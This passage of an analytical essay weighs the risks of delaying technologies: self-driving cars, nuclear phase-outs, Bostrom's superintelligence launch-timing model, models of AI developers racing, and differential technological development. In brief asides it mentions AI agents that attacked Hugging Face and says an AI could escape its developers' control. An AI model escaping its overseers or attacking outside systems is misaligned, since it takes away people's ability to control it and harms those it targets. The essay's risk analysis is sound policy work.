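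*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, applies this accounting to self-driving cars. It compares allowing the cars to be sold once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long run, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions they tried. The death tolls were similar in the best case for waiting, and in the worst case waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

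RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures in the model. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035, take 40 years to account for 80 percent of all miles driven, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

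In a rough version of the calculation, adoption and safety both rise in straight lines between RAND's dates, and the number of deaths without the cars stays constant. The early policy then saves 1.9 times as many lives as the late one, the same ratio as RAND's. It saves only about 7 percent of those lives before 2035, while the cars are still improving. It saves most of them later, because a large share of drivers already have self-driving cars by the time the cars are very safe.

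The early policy's advantage doesn't depend much on the cars learning from experience. If they stayed only 10 percent safer until 2040 and then jumped to 90 percent, the early policy would still save about 70 percent more lives than the late one. The advantage does depend on people taking decades to replace their cars. If the late policy matched the early policy's share of driving in 2040, the early policy would save only about 17 percent more lives. RAND's result is therefore a poor guide to technologies that spread quickly, such as software.

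A public backlash could also reverse the result. Kalra warns that one crash could halt the industry, and thinks the right policy is probably somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose an early launch might provoke a permanent ban, so that the cars saved no lives, while a late launch carried no such risk. With RAND's figures, the early launch would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a ban was above 47 percent. If the backlash only delayed the cars until 2040, the early launch would lose nothing.

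Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company when the report came out, though RAND says neither he nor his employers influenced it. The report also leaves open how to tell whether a car is 10 percent safer than a human driver before large numbers of people use it, and there was no accepted way to do so at the time.

### What the crash data show

Companies ran their own fleets of driverless taxis in a few cities instead of putting the cars on general sale in 2020. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now has by far the longest public record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Human Progress reports that the study found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than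 human drivers would have had, and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians.

Waymo's own more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large improvement. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with police records from the same areas. In the study period, 2021 to 2024, companies had to report even tiny bumps involving driverless cars, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. The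 reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 3 percent higher.

These data are limited because the driverless cars stayed off freeways. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes also had nobody inside, which lowers the number of injuries. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars may have a much smaller advantage over a sober, attentive driver. The age of human-driven cars seems to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

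Deaths are too rare to compare with any confidence. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but their figures imply that human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes.

Together, the studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause less harm per mile than the drivers they replace. With a crash rate 68 percent lower, people would have to travel more than three times as far before total crashes rose. But the studies don't test the policy RAND favored. Waymo's cars are closer to RAND's 75 percent standard than to its 10 percent one, so their safety record doesn't show what would happen if companies sold cars barely better than people.

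Two crashes give some idea of how strong a backlash can be. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these crashes reduced public confidence and shut down both companies' programs. But they did not stop Waymo, so the worst case that Kalra feared has not happened.

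Replacing many drivers with one computer program also means that a single fault can affect a whole fleet rather than one car. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that American regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, since most reported incidents came after it. Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents. But a fault that made thousands of cars crash on the same day would not appear in the average crash rate until that day, so a low average is weak evidence about the worst case.

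### When countries give up nuclear power

Germany and Japan did roughly the opposite by shutting down nuclear reactors, whose rare accidents frightened people. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and the last three in 2023.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict how each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. Their 2019 working paper estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

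The closures would have saved lives only if accidents at the closed reactors would otherwise have killed more than 1,100 people a year on average. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl disaster could eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. An accident that deadly would have had to happen at the closed reactors about every four years. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of the highest severity. At that rate, eight reactors would cause about five deaths a year if each accident killed 4,000 people. Some estimates of Chernobyl's toll are several times higher, but even those would put the average below 1,100 deaths a year.

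The estimate of 1,100 is uncertain because it depends on how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes, and on the assumption that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. If the closures sped up that construction, they caused fewer deaths than estimated. The estimated total cost to society fell from about 12 billion dollars a year in the working paper to between 3 and 8 billion euros in the published version.

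Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato reached a larger figure in *Implications of Energy and CO2 Emission Changes in Japan and Germany after the Fukushima Accident* (2019). They estimated that Japan and Germany could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil-fuel power instead of nuclear power. They multiplied the amount of electricity by an average number of deaths per unit, and so assumed that the nuclear power would have replaced only fossil fuels, not imports.

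Higher electricity prices also did harm in Japan. After the accident, the country gradually shut down all of its reactors and imported more fuel, which raised prices by different amounts in different regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). They found that where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more people died in very cold weather. They estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

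In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka studied Japan's campaigns to save electricity and found that deaths rose on very hot days as people used less air conditioning. The two estimates may partly overlap, so we can't simply add them.

Critics can reasonably object that many of the Japanese deaths came from how the country handled the shortage. The government could have paid for heating in poor households or told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on. The accident had also just shown that some plants were poorly protected against tsunamis, so keeping every reactor running would not have been safe either. A fair assessment would compare the shutdown with a program that closed the most exposed reactors for repairs and kept the others open.

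### Counting death itself as the danger

In Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, the greater danger is ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from aging and disease, and he supposes that a successful superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. If so, people would die during a delay whom superintelligence could have saved, even if nothing unusual happens.

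His choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the possibility that safety research will make a later launch safer. The timing model adds it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 2.5 percent, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, which is about 0.07 percent. These correspond to 40 and 1,400 remaining years of life. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and safety research lowers that probability at a continuous rate r. The life expectancy of someone alive now, if the launch happens at time t, is

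(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success would bring. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk of the launch has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

or immediately if it is already lower. The table applies the rule to several rates of safety progress.

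| Yearly reduction in launch risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and progress is neither fast nor very slow. Fast progress makes the risk small within a few years, so there is no need to wait long. If progress is very slow, waiting is nearly useless because most people would die before the launch became much safer.

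The recommended waits change when Bostrom makes the model more realistic, but they rarely reach many decades. For example, if people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before it, the nine-year wait in the table becomes about 11 years. Waits also lengthen if people value an extra year less when they already expect to live for centuries. Waits usually get shorter if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer.

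Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly and then pause comes from a version of his model in which the rate of safety progress varies over time. He expects a burst of progress once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, followed by diminishing returns, so the best pause at that point often lasts a few months or years. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

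The best launch date also differs from person to person. With 10 percent progress a year and a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula puts it about four months away for someone with 10 years left to live, and almost 13 years away for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off people generally favors an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

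The model's results depend on how large the old danger is. If a medical breakthrough cut the ordinary death rate by 90 percent without superintelligence, the nine-year wait would become about 32 years, and the acceptable launch risk would drop from 19 percent to under 2 percent. Better medicine would therefore be a reason to develop AI more slowly. Any safer way of reducing the old danger weakens the case for a risky replacement, just as better driver-assistance systems weaken the case for rushing the release of driverless cars.

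### The people who would come later

Bostrom's model counts only people alive now, so it measures extinction as the loss of their remaining years. The usual reply is that extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, because survivors of the second could rebuild.

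In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill half of all people would then count the same as a launch with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The average person alive today has the same chance of dying in both cases, but only the second launch could end humanity.

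The effect on timing is large. Suppose the technology's risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year as safety improves. In Binder's model, which considers only humanity's survival, the best wait is 38 years if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and the risk at launch is 0.9 percent. Bostrom's rule gives a wait of nine years and a launch risk of 19 percent.

Including the background hazard, the total extinction risk is about 19 percent for the earlier launch and 5 percent for the later one. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die of ordinary causes during the additional 28 years of waiting. The earlier launch's higher extinction risk would add about 1.2 billion deaths, on average, among the 8.2 billion people now alive. If only people now alive count, the earlier launch leads to fewer deaths on average. If about 4 billion future people count equally,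 the two options are roughly even, and if there are more future people than that, the later launch is better.

In the discussion under the forum version of his paper, Bostrom says that he would not endorse counting only the living, all things considered, but that this stance may be part of a more plausible view. One commenter there expected people to quote the paper anyway, as vague support for acceleration. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring a rush and calls that position abhorrent. Häggström is 58, so under the model he should want an earlier launch than most people do, but he worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65.

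Counting future people also has uncomfortable results. If humanity's future would contain 10 trillion people, lowering the risk of extinction by just 0.0006 percentage points would justify a one-year delay that led to about 62 million deaths from aging and disease. Few people could accept this if their parent or child were among the 62 million, and nobody can measure such a small change in risk.

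### When one of the losses is final

Comparing expected deaths works for cars and power plants, but it is misleading when one of the dangers could end humanity. Suppose one technology kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a 1 in 8 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion. Both cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. But after deaths from the first technology, society can find out what went wrong and try something safer, while a catastrophe from the second would leave nobody to do so.

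Both options in RAND's comparison are recoverable, since a country that adopts a disappointing car can take it off the road. A reactor accident can ruin a region for decades, but the rest of the world can still respond. Adding up deaths is reasonable for both cars and reactors if the estimates include the rare large accidents.

Bostrom weighs the risk of extinction against deaths from aging. Aging kills nearly everyone eventually, but humanity has always survived it, so it adds nothing to the cumulative risk X. Preventing those deaths might justify a dangerous launch, but it can't make extinction less likely.

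A new technology can lower X by replacing another danger only if that danger is also existential. Superintelligence, for example, might prevent nuclear wars and engineered pandemics. If it removed a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, launching ten years earlier would reduce X by 0.01, enough to offset about 1 percentage point of additional risk from the launch. In *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, Binder writes that he was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. These figures allow some launch risk, but far less than the 19 or 69 percent that Bostrom's rule allows when it weighs that risk against ordinary deaths.

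## What happens when one developer slows down and its rivals do not?

A slowdown by a whole society delays every level of a technology, but when one company or country slows down alone, someone else may reach the same level almost as soon. If that developer is less careful, the slowdown can make catastrophe more likely, even if a slowdown by everyone would have made it less likely. One developer's slowdown can also lead its rivals to slow down, because they have less to fear from taking their time.

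The first possibility gets most of the attention. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that ethically minded developers who slow down would give unscrupulous ones an advantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. Some people go further and conclude that a careful leader should hurry to reach the most dangerous stage before anyone else.

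### Should a careful leader hurry?

Suppose a careful leader's launch has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a reckless rival's has a 50 percent chance. By slowing down, the leader could cut its own risk to 10 percent, but the rival might then launch first. If only the first launch matters, slowing down lowers the total risk as long as the rival's chance of launching first is below 25 percent.

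That threshold depends on how much more careful the leader is. If the rival's launch carried a 25 percent risk instead of 50 percent, slowing down would be safer unless the rival had more than a 67 percent chance of overtaking. Any developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and being ahead is not evidence that it is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the leading companies. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because they can shape its rules and norms. That is mainly an argument about who should hold power, and an AI built in a democracy could still escape its developers' control.

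The rival also has to be close enough to overtake. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, which leaves room for a short slowdown but not a long one. Many safety measures would use up very little of that lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety proposals would set America back by perhaps 1 or 2 percent in the race. If followers progress largely by copying, a slower leader may also slow them down. The essay *America First* suggests that American companies might therefore slow the whole frontier and keep their lead, though its author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much foreign models depend on American ones.

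Finally, hurrying lowers the total risk only if the leader uses its early success to stop the rival's launch or make it safer. If the rival still launches its own system later, at a 50 percent risk, the total risk is 60 percent when the leader hurries and 55 percent when it goes slowly, so hurrying makes things worse even though the careful developer wins. Trying to stop the rival is also dangerous, since a country that expects to lose its independence might attack first. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that pushing to win would be a major blunder for the United States even if American superintelligence were sure to be obedient and in the right hands.

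### How rivalry cuts into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so lowering s helps a team as much as raising c by the same amount. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

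Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s × (1 − e). It holds back as long as the first number is no larger than the second, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.15, the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

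This supports part of the case for keeping a lead, but the leader in the model is careful only because it is ahead. The teams have the same goals, so a rival with the same lead would be equally careful. The lead also lowers the risk only because the leader uses all of it to take precautions. It would not make a developer any safer if the developer never slowed down and used the lead to get further ahead.

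The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by cutting corners. Knowing where they stand also raises the risk, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to skimp on safety.

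### When it is safer for the follower to catch up

In that model, a close race is the most dangerous kind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that this isn't always true when competitors can wait and learn.

Two states compete to use a new technology first. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version it knows how to build. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows with time, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. A state with less knowledge can reduce the danger by deploying a version weaker than the best it can build.

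With the values used for one chart, deploying the best version a state can build carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, and deploying a version one step below carries a 1 percent risk. A follower at the lowest level has no weaker version to deploy. If it is desperate to win, it takes the 11 percent risk, but once it catches up, it can deploy a version as capable as its earlier one at a 1 percent risk. The shared danger therefore falls when the follower catches up, if enmity is high and its weaker technology has a good chance of winning. If enmity is moderate or the weaker technology is poor, the follower doesn't deploy while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up.

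Stafford and colleagues compare a trailing developer to a runner in a race. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating. A runner between these two positions is dangerous because they can still win, but only by cheating.

In this model, a careful leader may have a reason to hurry, because it can end the race before a reckless follower causes a disaster. But by hurrying, the leader takes a greater risk itself. The paper warns against taking its results as advice to widen or narrow gaps between great powers, and suggests that reducing enmity may work better. In the model, lower enmity never raises the risk.

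### When restraint spreads

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. Rivals gain nothing from responding to a commitment they expect the firm to break.

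The same model explains why firms might race even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. If a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it races, staying out gives it little protection, so it may as well try to win. A company's decision to keep racing is therefore not evidence that it considers the race safe.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would slow down out of self-interest. In their model, each firm can advance its capability at any speed up to a maximum, while safety advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the level safety has reached, and the hazard stays the same or rises as that gap widens.

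In one modeled example, the leader starts exactly at the safe level, with its rival slightly behind. The leader can race, or it can advance only as fast as safety does and let the rival catch up. If the rival catches up and keeps racing, the leader gets 1.5 percent less value than if it had raced at once. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, solving the model's formulas shows that the leader gets about 7 percent more. A leader that cared only about profit should therefore slow down if it saw at least a 17 percent chance that the rival would follow.

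Each firm in this example wants to slow down if it expects the other to. The example is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Axios uses that comparison, and the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes it. When the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. In a middle range, which includes this example, both firms racing and both firms slowing down are stable outcomes. When the danger is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slowed.

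All this assumes that firms see each other's progress. If a firm can develop a model in secret for some months before releasing it, it can build a lead that its rival discovers too late. In the middle range, a joint slowdown therefore lasts only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, which is another reason for the first of Amodei's three steps.

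Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous, but in their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react afterward. Information helps when firms can respond to each other over time, as AI companies can.

### Three labs with and without a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the difference between restraint by one lab and restraint by all. Gan adds competition among three identical labs to the takeoff model used earlier. Each lab runs its own models and contributes a third of the danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

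Racing labs use 50 percent of their computing power to advance their models, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' combined payoff, they would use 0.06 percent, take 69 months and run a risk of about 6 percent. That share is enough because computing power doubles every six months and is about 2,900 times as large by the end.

The next table compares one lab that limits its research with a rule that limits all three.

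| Limit on the share of computing power for research | Risk if one lab obeys it | Share its rivals then choose | Risk if all three obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 46% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 35% | 6% |

One lab's strictest restraint reduces risk by only 27 percent as much as the common rule does, mostly by removing that lab's own contribution to the danger. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent. Their response lowers it by another 4 percentage points.

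That response also depends on the size of the prize. Gan shows that when one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is smaller. The baseline is exactly at the boundary between the two. Even so, restraint doesn't raise the risk with these numbers. If both rivals responded by putting all the computing power they could into research, the risk would be about 68 percent, still below 75 percent.

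Restraint is safe here because the labs' dangers add up, so stopping any one lab always lowers the total. In the earlier example of the careful leader, only the first launch mattered, and if the leader held back, a reckless rival could launch first. People who disagree about slowing down alone may be making different assumptions about whether the dangers add up or only the first launch matters. For example, the risk of a pathogen leak at one laboratory adds to the risk from all the others, while a race to build a system that would take control of all the others has only one winner.

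The race is unsafe under either assumption. A lab that expects its rivals to continue may be right that slowing down alone would achieve little, but the race would still carry a 75 percent risk, compared with 6 percent for a joint slowdown. If one lab can achieve little by slowing down alone, that is a reason to require the others to slow down too.

### What drives the gap

Gan assumed the speed of the race by setting the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the 50 percent research share. Gan's result is how much more slowly the same labs would go under a common rule.

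A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative risk, X, by at least 0.083. Of this threshold, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 from the contest for the prize. If all the labs follow a common rule, only the impatience remains, so they keep slowing down until another month would lower X by just 0.0025.

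If the prize stopped depending on speed, the risk would fall to 12 percent. If the prize still depended on speed but each lab took into account all the danger it creates, the risk would fall to 33 percent. The two causes amplify each other, so how much of the risk is attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the scenario | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
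|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
| Two labs instead of three | 53% | 6% |
| Four labs | 81% | 6% |
| An early finish matters half as much for the prize | 49% | 6% |
| Safety research a quarter less productive | 89% | 7% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 44% | 3.5% |
| Full-speed takeoff of 9 months | 77% | 10% |
| Full-speed risk of 25% | 25% | 4% |

The common rule does much better in every row, but every row assumes that safety research works. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule. The benefit also depends heavily on the full-speed risk. When that risk is 25 percent, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

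The 69-month schedule isn't necessarily the best for society. The calculation leaves out what customers would gain from better models and what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe, and these omissions bias the result in opposite directions.

### Rules that bind every lab

More safety work does not remove the incentive to race. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates the effect of such an agreement if it raised every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. Racing labs would then put the rest of their computing power into advancing their models, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would fall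 to about 4 percent.

In the model, complete openness would have the same effect as a common rule. If every lab immediately published its findings about AI capabilities, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger at all of them. Each lab would then have the same reason to slow down as the group has. This works only if labs withhold nothing, and it would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

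A rule that binds every American lab is still a one-sided slowdown if Chinese labs don't follow it. If fear of losing the lead limits the delay to 12 months, the risk in Gan's model is 47 percent at the best common research share and the usual level of safety research. That is 28 percentage points lower than in the race. Removing most of the remaining risk would require much more safety research or an agreement that includes the foreign rival.

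## Can protective technologies be sped up ahead of dangerous ones?

In most of the models so far, all technologies speed up or slow down together, but governments and funders usually decide about one technology at a time. They can fund vaccine research without funding weapons research, or restrict one type of biology experiment while allowing others. These choices change the order in which technologies arrive, which can matter more than the overall speed.

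Bostrom named this approach *differential technological development* in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how soon it came and perhaps what came before it. He argued that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons as late as possible.

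In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapt the idea for research funders and regulators. They distinguish technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it. A *safety* technology modifies the dangerous one, as carbon capture modifies a coal plant. A *defensive* technology limits the harm without changing the dangerous one, as a vaccine does. A *substitute* gives the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps these categories.

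People have to adopt a protective technology as well as invent it. *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter by Sandberg that draws on the same work, mentions permissive action links, locks that in the 1960s began to reduce the risk of American nuclear weapons being misused. The military resented them and took many years to fully adopt them, and the codes may have been all zeros. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers such cases because it refers to the "implementation" of technologies. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017) records that Bostrom wrote of their "development" instead in that book.

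### The same technologies in a different order

Suppose three technologies arrive over 30 years, one every ten years: tools that make it easy to engineer a deadly pathogen, a network that detects new diseases early, and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. In this invented example, the tools alone create a hazard of 1 percent a year. Detection halves that hazard and vaccines cut it by 80 percent, so with both in place it is 0.1 percent a year.

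| Order of arrival | Hazard per year, years 10–20 | Hazard per year, years 20–30 | X by year 30 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, detection, vaccines | 1% | 0.5% | 0.15 | 14% |
| Tools, vaccines, detection | 1% | 0.2% | 0.12 | 11% |
| Detection, tools, vaccines | None | 0.5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Vaccines, tools, detection | None | 0.2% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Detection and vaccines, then tools | None | None | 0 | 0% |

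Every society in the table has all three technologies by year 30 and faces the same hazard from then on. If the society in the first row did everything twice as fast, its risk by year 30 would fall from 14 to 9 percent. If it instead kept its original speed but got detection before the tools, its risk would fall to 5 percent.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that the danger of a new technology depends on which others already exist. Bostrom's urn can hide this if one imagines each ball as dangerous or harmless in itself. An easy way to make nuclear explosions would start a period of vulnerability, and a later technology that made it affordable to stop them would end it. Sandberg's historical example is vaccines. He sees no strong reason why they had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought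 to the Americas.

### Can anyone change the order?

Sandberg reviews past attempts to ban technologies and finds that none was completely effective, but that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide. For example, nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to produce, and hardly anyone wants to clone a human being. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, as the American government found when it tried to limit the spread of encryption software in the 1990s.

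An imperfect ban can still be useful. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen writes that Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, and compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. In the first row of the table, a ban that only delayed the tools from year 10 to year 20 would cut the risk from 14 to 5 percent. *Balancing Research's Risks and Rewards* (Gwynne, 2025) reports that 38 researchers called in *Science* for a temporary halt to the development of mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose reversed molecular structures might let them get past immune systems.

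Speeding up a protective technology requires less agreement than holding back a dangerous one. Suppose ten laboratories could each start a dangerous project, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent. This problem is called the *unilateralist's curse*. Sandberg notes that the same effect helps protective work, because one willing funder is enough. If ten funders each have an independent 20 percent chance of seeing the value of a vaccine project, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89 percent.

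Sustained support can also make a protective technology much cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by about 89 percent. Solar power became competitive long after the world had come to depend on fossil fuels. This fits a point in the working-paper version, *Differential technology development* (2022), that the approach can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology.

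Markets will not provide all of this protection. Nielsen argues that they reward safety well when customers suffer the harm immediately, as airline passengers do in a crash, and poorly when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or falls on other people. A company can expect few sales of a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has made yet, so public or charitable funders would probably have to pay for it.

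### A dangerous technology that protects against others

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help defend against advanced nanotechnology, which might produce destructive machines that copy themselves. He thought superintelligence should come first because nanotechnology would do little to make it safer. He made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, adding that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks and make fewer accidental mistakes with new technologies than people do.

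Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives, nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance, and a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent.

Having nanotechnology first would be safer if researchers used the extra years before superintelligence to bring its risk below about 11 percent. The argument for having superintelligence first also depends on it helping defenders more than attackers, which Nielsen says is "not obvious at all." If superintelligence doubled the risk from nanotechnology instead of removing it, the total risk of having superintelligence first would be 36 percent.

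*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if superintelligence's own risk is high compared with the combined risk from other sources. It treats AI as probably the most dangerous single transition, so another year's delay might help even if nobody could delay the other technologies. A delay of centuries probably wouldn't help, because safety research would bring diminishing returns while other dangerous technologies arrived. Binder's model of when to launch assumes a constant background hazard. If that hazard rises as those technologies get closer, the best wait is shorter.

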